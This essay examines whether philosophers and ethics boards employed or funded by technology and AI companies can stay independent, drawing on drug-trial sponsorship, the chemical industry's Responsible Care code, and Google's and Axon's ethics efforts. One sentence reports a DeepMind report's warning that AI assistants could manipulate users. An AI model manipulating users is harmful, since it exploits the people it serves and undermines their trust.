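The best evidence that sponsors influence research comes from trials of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (uncertainty range 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). So if 50 in every 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

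The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less closely. Lundh and colleagues thought sponsors introduced a bias that standard checks of a trial's methods don't catch. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, for instance, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap could also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

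The nearest equivalent for technology is a study of social media research. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Research with such ties was less likely to examine the effects of features that shape a whole platform. This looks like a narrower scope of inquiry, but companies may not have imposed it. They may prefer to work with researchers who were already more interested in users than in platforms.

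For AI ethics, the evidence is mostly about who takes the money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies, and the same was true of those who worked on AI ethics. The paper compares this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison is suggestive, but counting grants can't show that any professor would have written something different without one.

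The matter is also unsettled for bioethics. In 2008 Richard Sharp and colleagues found that only 5 of 460 research reports in leading bioethics journals acknowledged industry funding. But their count relied on authors' disclosures and covered only surveys and other empirical studies, leaving out the moral arguments that make up most of the field. A company that wanted help with a moral controversy would have little reason to pay for a survey. *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott, 2005) listed papers closer to companies' interests. Eli Lilly had funded one on the ethics of recruiting homeless people for research, and makers of antidepressants had funded another on the ethics of testing mood-altering drugs against placebos.

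### What carries over to philosophy

In one respect, a sponsored philosophy paper is safer than a sponsored drug trial. Readers of a trial can't see the patients and may never learn about a second trial that failed. A philosopher's premises and reasoning are on the page, so a hostile reader can check them without a laboratory. If the paper defending placebo trials contains a bad argument, the argument is equally bad no matter who reads it or who paid for it.

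A doctor can eventually discover that a drug doesn't work, but Rasmussen notes that moral advice can't be tested afterwards in this way. If Larkfield's philosopher approves a product and the customers are content, that doesn't prove she was right. A mistaken moral argument can therefore survive as long as somebody keeps paying people to repeat it.

A technology company can shape ethics research by choosing which questions to fund, much as a drug company can shape a trial by choosing the rival treatment. It can pay for work on how to make a product fair and for none on whether to sell it. Even if every resulting paper were sound, a legislator who read them all would get a lopsided idea of what philosophers worry about. The sociologists Raymond De Vries and Charles Bosk observed in 2004 that bioethicists don't answer questions nobody asks them. They suggested that government agencies, foundations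 and companies pay into a common fund, so that researchers could study a wider range of questions and no single funder could capture them.

Rasmussen was fairly relaxed about harm to patients, because the Food and Drug Administration may still stop a dangerous trial that a bought ethicist has approved. Most AI products reach the public without any comparable approval, so an in-house philosopher's mistakes and silence are likely to matter more.

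### Philosophers inside technology companies

Joshua Cohen, a well-known political philosopher, joined the faculty of Apple University, the company's internal training programme, in the 2010s. Bietti wrote in 2021 that Apple had kept this in-house philosopher from appearing in public. That may be an exaggeration, since he and Archon Fung of Harvard published an essay on democracy and the digital public sphere that year. But the essay was largely about social media, which is far more other companies' business than Apple's. A philosopher may keep nearly all of her academic freedom and lose only the part that concerns her employer, which is the part the public most needs her to have.

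Google DeepMind's philosophers publish a good deal about technology that Google sells. In 2024 Iason Gabriel and dozens of co-authors released *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report of more than 250 pages. The report warned that assistants could manipulate their users and that people might come to depend on them emotionally. Google was building such assistants at the time. The report dealt mainly with how to develop them responsibly, and gave no sustained answer to whether a company that depends on advertising revenue should build them at all.

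In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers, and that staff found it most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. The main motive seems to have been commercial secrecy, and the report was about research in general rather than philosophy, but a moral criticism of Gemini would presumably make it look bad too.

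The philosopher Joe Carlsmith publicly criticised Anthropic as he was joining it. In a November 2025 essay, he announced that he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the company itself might play an important part in the catastrophe. He took the job anyway because he thought he could help make the outcome better. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell with substantial contributions from Carlsmith, includes a milder criticism. It concedes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

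Few companies in any industry would let an employee write this. It is good evidence that Anthropic's philosophers are free to discuss whether the whole enterprise is too dangerous, but weaker evidence that they are free to criticise particular decisions. Calling AI terribly powerful does little commercial harm to a company that sells it, and every rival faces the same charge. A philosopher who wrote that Anthropic should not have released last month's model, or had given safety too little weight in a certain contract, would test that freedom more. There are few public examples of such criticism from current employees of any of these companies.

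Leaving doesn't always free people to speak either. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given up a doctorate in philosophy to work on AI, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and let people keep their shares. What former staff say can therefore be a misleading guide to the independence of a company's philosophers, since for years the public could not have known that people leaving OpenAI had a financial reason not to criticise it.

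In-house philosophers' contracts are therefore better evidence of their independence than their own accounts of it. A philosopher may sincerely report that nobody has ever interfered with her work, but this would also be true if she had never written anything the company had reason to interfere with. She could give outsiders better evidence by publishing the terms under which she works: whether the company reviews her papers before publication, on what grounds it may stop one, and what she may say after she leaves.

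### Limits outside a company

A public body can narrow an inquiry too. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists by Thomas Metzinger's count. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, drafted "red lines" for the group's guidelines. Corporate members had that phrase removed, and the guidelines published in April 2019 used "critical concerns" instead.

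The group needed a text that all its members could accept, so those who wanted no prohibitions could block them without anyone threatening Metzinger's salary. This narrows the scope of an inquiry in a different way from the one Bietti describes, and independent funding wouldn't prevent it. The membership and the voting rules would have to change. The case is also evidence against the idea that people from industry always want the same outcome, since one of them had helped to write the red lines.

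Elliott had seen something similar while serving on a psychiatric hospital's research review board. Companies were sponsoring trials in which patients with severe depression or acute psychosis would receive placebos for up to eight weeks, although effective drugs existed. He argued that the university's own guidelines prohibited this. Many of the board's members were psychiatrists who ran such trials or their subordinates, and the board kept approving the trials. Eventually the hospital dissolved the board and appointed a new one.

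Yet Metzinger was freer to criticize the work than most company philosophers are. The limits applied to the group's document and not to him, so he could denounce the guidelines in a newspaper the day they came out and remain a professor. The red lines also reappeared later. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring. A narrow mandate seems to do much less damage to an inquiry when the people conducting it are free to criticize the mandate.

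### The AI ethicist's dilemma

Suppose a philosopher knows all this and still thinks she could do some good inside a company. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2023) analyse her situation in *The AI Ethicist’s Dirty Hands Problem*. (Philosophers use "dirty hands" to mean doing something wrong to bring about something good.) She has found a serious problem with AI, and the most effective way to be heard is to use the power of the companies that cause it, by working for them, taking their grants or building an audience on their platforms. But this may strengthen the companies and make the problem harder to solve, especially if she succeeds in publicising it.

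They examine the choice using three moral theories. Virtue ethics, which judges acts by what a person of good character would do, counts against saying one thing and doing another, and an audience that notices the mismatch will also trust the ethicist less. Under consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, she has to weigh the benefits of using the company's power against the traffic and respectability she brings to the company, which can display her as proof that it welcomes criticism. Under deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, she has to consider what would happen if every ethicist did the same. The companies would grow more powerful and nobody would be left to oppose them.

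The last of these arguments is the least convincing. If every ethicist refused to work for a company, no ethicist inside would see a product before its release, and that would also be bad. Few careers would pass the test of what would happen if everyone chose them. Sætra and colleagues themselves recommend combining work inside and outside companies, which allows some people to take the jobs, though they think lasting change requires outside pressure and, above all, government regulation.

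More troublingly, they expect the job to change how insiders think. Insiders will chase relatively minor problems, they predict, become absorbed in the technical details of existing products, and gradually lose sight of anything larger. Outsiders instead risk being ignored by the people who matter. A philosopher can probably tell when people are ignoring her, but she is much less likely to notice that her own questions have become smaller.

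They suggest that it may help an ethicist to imagine in detail whether her employer would listen, do nothing or punish her if she reported an awkward finding inside the company, and then if she made it public. If she is afraid to find out, she has learned something about the scope of her work that no mandate would state. The exercise works badly for anyone who has stopped reaching awkward findings, so she would do well to try it before she accepts the job and to keep a note of her answers.

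Sætra admits that acting on such conclusions is hard. In *To Post or Not to Post*, he calls himself a hypocrite for writing about the dilemma while still using the social network X until mid-2024. He adds that he has tenure at a decent university in a safe country, and that people without these things can less easily risk offending powerful companies. He still thinks most of them stay for their own benefit and not on principle. But a junior researcher with rent to pay may reasonably think, without trying to justify selfishness, that people with safer jobs should bear more of the burden of refusing.

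### If someone worse would take the job

Many people who accept a morally doubtful job tell themselves that somebody worse would otherwise get it. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

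Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which people should produce the most well-being overall, George should take the job because his family gains and the weapons come a little more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and he was surer that it was not *obviously* right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to prevent others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. Asking him to drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice produces the most well-being attacks his integrity, by which Williams meant the unity between a person's deepest commitments and his actions.

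An ethicist's position differs from George's in two ways. Many ethicists who join AI companies don't think the companies should close, so the job doesn't violate any of their deep commitments. George could do good only by working slowly at what he was hired to do, whereas the ethicist's job, at least officially, is to object. If she can really object, the job may suit her convictions very well. Her integrity is at risk when the company pays her for her honest judgement and then expects her to keep part of it to herself.

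Even someone who rejects Williams's view and cares only about results should be careful with the argument from replacement. It reduces the good she can claim as well as the harm. If she would stop three unfair products a year at Larkfield and the next candidate would stop one, she adds only two. She also leaves a gap elsewhere. Suppose she would stop four a year at a watchdog group, and her replacement there would stop three. Together, the two posts would stop six products if she went to Larkfield and five if she stayed with the watchdog, so she should go, even though she would personally stop fewer. But if the watchdog can't afford to replace her, the total falls to three if she goes, and she should stay. Companies pay well and attract many applicants, while campaigning groups often struggle to fill a post, so the fact that somebody else would take the company job will often be a better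 reason to decline it than to accept it.

It also matters how the other candidate would be worse. A timid unknown would stop fewer products than a respected philosopher, but would also be less useful to the company as an advertisement. The philosopher's standing both gives her more influence within the company and improves its public image, so she can't provide one benefit without the other.

An ethicist who accepts a company job because somebody worse would otherwise take it faces a further difficulty once she is there. There will always be somebody worse, so the argument is just as good after the company has ignored her advice for five years as it was on her first day, and it can never give her a reason to leave. Anyone who relies on it would be wise to write down beforehand what would make her resign, and to give a copy to a friend who doesn't work there.

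## Self-regulation and the harm done by appearing ethical

Suppose a philosopher takes a job at Larkfield, keeps her independence, and persuades the managers to fix every biased product she finds. Bietti's first two arguments have little force against her, because her work does some good and she is free to follow her questions wherever they lead. Bietti's third argument may still count against the arrangement. It concerns what other people come to believe, or stop thinking about, once they know that the company has a philosopher. In outline:

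1. When a company visibly attends to the ethics of something it does, people become readier to accept it.
2. They then scrutinise the company less, argue about small repairs instead of alternatives, and press less hard for a law.
3. Some of the conduct they stop contesting is objectionable, and some of the alternatives they stop considering are better.
4. So visible ethics work can harm the public even when it is sincere and useful.

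Bietti calls the effect in the first premise a "legitimacy buffer" for objectionable conduct, and she thinks ethics rhetoric may end up "freezing popular imagination". In her view, Facebook's Oversight Board keeps attention on individual posts and away from the algorithms that determine what people see. She adds that when the public is apathetic, the job of policing a new technology passes from rich companies and government departments to activist groups that can barely afford it.

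### Misleading people without lying

Larkfield can mislead people without lying, since everything it announces could be true. If it reports that an independent tester checked a product and found no bias, a legislator may conclude that hiring software no longer needs her attention, even if nobody at Larkfield said so or hoped she would think it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on bad motives. A sincere announcement reassures people at least as well as a cynical one, and probably better, since sincere people tend to be more convincing.

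Appearing ethical can do harm even when an ethics office gets results. An office that has removed a tenth of the bias can show critics its figures, which makes it harder to expose than one that has achieved nothing.

The legislator in this example has a false belief, and Larkfield could correct it by stating what the tester did not examine. Bietti's worry about imagination is harder to address. Suppose a parliamentary committee has two afternoons to discuss hiring software and spends both on how to test it for bias. Its members may believe nothing false, but they never ask whether employers should rank people by machine at all. A longer list of disclaimers would not help them much.

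One objection is that every partial improvement reduces the demand for a bigger one. A town that fills its potholes will hear fewer calls for a new road, but it should still fill them. If an industry code removes a tenth of some harm and the public worries a tenth less, that response is sensible. So the second premise must mean that scrutiny falls by *more* than the harm does. Bietti notes that companies present these efforts as panaceas, which could have that effect. But calling a modest measure a panacea is exaggeration, which the ordinary charge of ethics washing already covers. The third argument adds to that charge only if people relax too much even when the company describes its work accurately.

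One might also suspect that this is the first argument again with a side effect added, since the earlier calculation for Larkfield already included the chance that its ethics office would deprive the public of a law. But Bietti calls her concern "epistemic", meaning that it is about what people know and believe. This suggests a complaint that doesn't depend on results and is close to Satz's about lobbyists. The complaint is that a company that profits from a practice should not have so much influence over which objections to it people discuss. This applies to advertising too, but people expect an advertisement to be one-sided and may be less guarded with a company's ethicist.

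### Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law

The best evidence on the second premise comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies set up voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules from the government. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

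The programmes reassured not only voters but also activists and officials, who are supposed to follow the details, so the result is harder to explain by inattention. It also fits the third argument better than the usual charge of ethics washing, because the programmes were modest rather than fake.

Still, the participants may have been right to want less regulation. A strict rule costs money to comply with and enforce, and it achieves less if companies have already dealt with part of the problem. An experiment can establish that people want less regulation after hearing about a voluntary programme, but to decide whether they want *too little*, we would have to estimate what the rule would have been worth. Participants also didn't have years to hear from the programme's opponents or to see a member company cause a scandal. The effect may also differ for AI. A promise to make AI "fair" might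 reassure people less than a promise to reduce emissions because it is vaguer, or more because they can't check it.

If the result carries over to AI, a list of principles from one company should matter less than a promise by the whole industry. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made joint voluntary commitments at the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. This is awkward for defenders of voluntary promises, because a promise does the most direct good when every company joins and none has to fear being undercut by a rival, but that is also when it most reduces the demand for law.

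### What OpenAI writes about

Narrowing of debate is harder to test, because nobody can count the questions that people failed to ask. Researchers can, however, measure how often a company uses particular words. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used the word most was about the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included it. In 2024, the articles mentioned ethics 7 times and safety 687 times.

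Of 180 OpenAI research publications that the researchers reviewed, 31 (17%) mentioned ethics, and two of the three that mentioned it most had outside co-authors. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety" on its website, but only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text.

Wilfley and her co-authors conclude that OpenAI's emphasis on safety favours technical staff and questions of risk and compliance, and sidelines questions of justice. They also call this ethics washing, which is a little odd. If ethics washing begins with a signal about ethics, a company that hardly mentions ethics is a poor example of it. Talk of "safety" could count as such a signal, but then OpenAI has been talking about ethics constantly.

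The findings fit Bietti's third argument better. Somebody who learned about AI from OpenAI's website would often ask whether a model was safe and less often who would profit from it. But word counts are a crude measure. The website articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly as a reinforcement learning term unrelated to government. Counting a company's words also cannot establish that its readers' questions became narrower, as Bietti's argument requires.

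### The chemical industry's code

Industry codes are much older than AI, so researchers have had time to find out what some of them achieved. The American chemical industry adopted one, Responsible Care, in October 1989. The industry had a very poor reputation at the time, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

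The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt the code, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices covered what a company should set up and whom it should employ, but let the company decide how much pollution to eliminate. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement of "ongoing" waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

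King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, and 160 did by 1996.

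Members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and in the main analysis they also improved *more slowly* than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though this test relied on the few firms that joined late or left early. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

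They also considered innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were. They may also have done better on other parts of the code, such as emergency planning.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps because it turned critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

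This is good evidence for Bietti's first argument, as applied to codes whose members set their own targets and assess their own performance. Her second argument applies only to the drafting of a code, because a finished code is a set of instructions, and it hardly matters if instructions lack the special worth of an inquiry. A trade association founded to protect its members from harmful regulation was unlikely to conclude that some chemical should not be made, and a company drafting its own AI principles is in a similar position.

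On the third argument, King and Lenox describe how a code can work as a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies respond to public anger in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once they all adopt the same code, the worst polluter looks much like the best. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. If he was right, a programme that relieved its members of public pressure weakened one of the two main causes of the cleanup. A defender of the programme replied in the same article that a world summit in Johannesburg had just recognised it as one of the leading initiatives of its kind, so the code still had a good reputation two years after King and Lenox published their findings.

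### When self-regulation is welcome

Bietti thinks self-regulation can be welcome, for instance where a public agency is unlikely to regulate effectively and a voluntary approach can bring people real improvements. Online speech in the United States is a plausible example, because the First Amendment leaves the government little power to decide what a website may publish.

The success that King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care doesn't fit Bietti's first condition very well, because she welcomes self-regulation where the state is weak, and this case worked under a strong one. American nuclear power companies regulate themselves through an association called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who studied it closely, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the association had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called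 a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The association twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The two can be reconciled if writing rules and enforcing them are separate jobs. A government agency may know too little about reactors, or about AI, to write detailed rules, but still be able to punish a company for breaking rules that the industry wrote. Self-regulation would then be most welcome where the state lacks the knowledge to write rules but has the power to enforce them. King and Lenox similarly suggest that codes need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or the press. The chemical industry later took some of this advice. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

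Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies. But government regulation limited competition among nuclear companies, whereas AI companies compete fiercely. Outsiders also find it much harder to get information about AI companies. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law required factories to publish their toxic releases, and no similar law requires Larkfield to publish how many good applicants its software rejects.

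### How a promise can bind the company that makes it

Some scholars of organisations think critics dismiss companies' ethical claims too quickly. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that a gap between what a company says about its corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what it does is not necessarily bad, because the words may stimulate improvement. By "aspirational talk" they mean a company's descriptions of itself that its practices cannot yet live up to.

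In a later article, *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) explain how this might work. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that to say some things is to do them. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances, for example, has promised. Companies usually say something vaguer, such as that sustainability is an integral part of their values, perhaps deliberately, to keep critics quiet without committing to anything in particular. But the audience may treat the statement as a promise anyway, and the company can't control what people do with it. When the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", it faced numerous parodies and more pressure to give up fossil fuels.

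Koep (2018) studied the same idea in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*. According to Emerald Publishing, she interviewed people who work on corporate responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device". That is encouraging, but people whose work includes such statements would like to think the statements matter.

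Employees can also react badly. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* draws on interviews and other qualitative research at a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. It found that high aspirations raised the staff's moral expectations, and that employees may see a company that fails to meet them as hypocritical. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that if managers keep repeating rhetoric that mostly persuades themselves, the contradictions lead staff to disengage. A virtuous circle needs "agonistic" rhetoric, which makes room for open disagreement.

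A company's promise acts as Bietti's legitimacy buffer when people believe it and stop paying attention, whereas aspirational talk depends on people holding the company to its word. The same promise can prompt both reactions. The public may relax after reading Larkfield's pledge to test every product, while an engineer prints it out and quotes it in meetings. Whether the pledge does more good than harm then depends partly on how much power people like the engineer have.

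### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's AI principles are a good test because staff have been citing them to the company for years. Google published them in June 2018, after staff protested its military drone work. They listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. In 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter that cited the principles against the company's military contracts.

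In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with the same values should work together. The new principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights.

The following year, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to a BBC report summarised in 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", and rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where appropriate human oversight and control are missing. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over such concerns, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and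 to know little about them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies signed similar contracts.

Several people at Google tried to use its promises against the deal or left because of it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes fighting the deal from inside. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Turner took his case to Jeff Dean and messaged the chief executive, but a framework he had proposed was never evaluated, and Google quietly signed. Hassabis then maintained that the principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the 2025 version, but the 2018 version included a ban on weapons. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that a Google director also left over the Pentagon contracts.

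Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that she had lost faith in the company's loyalty to its stated values. Google's spokesperson replied that the company reviews its public sector contracts under a consistent process, which includes following its AI principles. Both appealed to Google's declared values, but the spokesperson's appeal would have been much harder to make under the old list, which included a promise not to build weapons. Almost any contract that mentions oversight can satisfy a promise of human oversight, whereas a company that has promised not to build weapons must either refuse the work or visibly withdraw the promise. Journalists noticed when Google withdrew its promise.

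Liguori's job was close to what Bietti's third argument describes. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently and reduce carbon emissions. Liguori now calls this "building the nice face of the devil". She felt hypocritical because her team talked about its good projects and never mentioned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. She could object to how the electricity work made the company look even if the work was sincere and useful. But an engineer's discomfort is not evidence that this work made the public think better of Nimbus, and most people had probably never heard of either project.

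Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori left over current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The AI industry's promises about catastrophic risk would therefore not have met her objection. If companies mostly make promises about future disasters, staff who worry about a contract signed last month have no relevant promise to cite.

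On balance, the 2018 pledge constrained Google slightly and temporarily. It probably contributed to one costly decision and gave critics inside the company a text to cite. It also helped calm a protest when employees had unusual power. They settled for a promise that the company could delete, when they might have done better to hold out for a more binding commitment. Eight years later, according to Breese, Liguori helped from outside the company to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff.

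### Safety frameworks and the laws that followed

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model develops dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Some have since weakened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Its new framework separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

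Both changes reflect the reasoning that a company that holds back alone loses ground to less careful rivals and may not make the world any safer. This is a respectable argument, and chemical companies faced much the same problem. But it was just as good in 2023, when the AI companies made promises with fewer conditions and took credit for them. The weaker promises still have some value. OpenAI paused work on Astra after adding its provision about rivals, partly because of test results under its framework.

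Some of these promises have since become law. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow one, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic had supported the bill. The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect by requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to.

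California's legislators did not lose interest in regulation despite companies' voluntary promises, which suggests that such promises don't simply remove the demand for law. The promises may well have made the legislators' task easier, since a company can hardly call a rule unworkable if it already claims to follow it. Christensen and his co-authors could reasonably count this as a success for aspirational talk.

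Bietti could point to what the law left out. A year earlier, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill that several large AI companies opposed. The law that passed is closer to what the companies were already doing. Like Responsible Care, it mostly requires them to have procedures and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days but does not need permission.

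## Ethics boards

A company that has published rules for itself can also appoint a board of outsiders to judge how well it follows them. This seems to meet part of Bietti's complaint, since a law professor or psychiatrist with another job doesn't depend on the company for a living. Whether it does depends on what the board is allowed to ask and what the company must do when the board objects.

### Google's advisory council

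Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. (Bietti's article mistakenly gives 26 May.) The company picked eight unpaid outsiders to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were going to meet four times a year, and Google's product teams could ignore their recommendations.

One of the eight members of Google's council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Her opposition to LGBT rights led 2,556 Google workers to sign a petition for her removal. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. Luciano Floridi, another member, called the decision to ask for James's advice "a grave error". Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

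If Google hoped the council would make it look ethical, the plan failed badly. This counts against a simple version of Bietti's third argument, that the appearance of ethics calms the public. But the petition was about who sat on the council. If Google had replaced James with someone the petitioners liked, the council would have gone ahead with no more power than before, and probably with far fewer critics. Some outsiders complained that the council had too little power, but that wasn't why it ended. So the episode also partly supports Bietti's worry that arguments about corporate ethics settle on details a company can easily fix.

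### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces. It set up an ethics board in 2018 with help from the Policing Project, a centre directed by Barry Friedman at New York University's law school. The board's role was advisory, and it could publish its advice.

In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. The board also wanted evidence that the technology would do some good, and it said no city should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process in which residents could object. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, agreed not to sell face matching on body cameras for the time being.

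Axon's board came close to drawing the kind of red line on policing that Bietti doubted a board could initiate. It also asked how the police would use the product. But Axon gave up only something it had not begun to sell, and it did not promise to give it up permanently.

In spring 2022 Axon brought its ethics board a plan for a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. On 24 May a gunman murdered nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, although board members had begged it to hold back, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

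As with Timnit Gebru's paper at Google, the objection had more effect once it was public. An advisory board can threaten to resign, but its members can carry out the threat only once, and how well it protects people depends on how much the product is worth to the company. Suppose Larkfield has an advisory board whose members will resign with probability 0.5 if managers overrule them, and that a mass resignation would cost the company $4 million in lost customers. Overruling the board would then cost an expected $2 million. Managers who care only about money will take the board's advice on products worth less than that and ignore it on products worth more, however much harm the products would do.

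Axon later formed a new advisory council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which checked passers-by against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. Axon's 2019 restraint depended on the state of the technology, so a trial of better technology doesn't clearly break it. But the old board had also asked for public debate beforehand, and Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment on the day they announced the trial. Friedman, who no longer advises Axon, told the Associated Press that the police shouldn't use such technology without a clear indication of its benefits.

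### A test for power

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade call an ethics office *symbolic* if it advertises ethical values but doesn't change what the rest of the company does. Google's council is their main example. To decide other cases, they borrow a theory of power inside organisations that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. On this theory, a unit has power if it meets three conditions, each to at least some degree:

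- It copes with uncertainty that affects other units. An ethics office might do this by working out how a product will affect people, or how regulators will react to it.
- It is hard to replace, because nobody else in the company or for hire has its expertise.
- It is central. Its work connects with the work of other units, and if it stopped, the company's main work would soon suffer.

They argue that an ethics office is symbolic if and only if it lacks power in this sense. An investigator could ask, for instance, whether the office is allowed to refuse a project, whether it has ever refused one, and what would go wrong if the company closed it.

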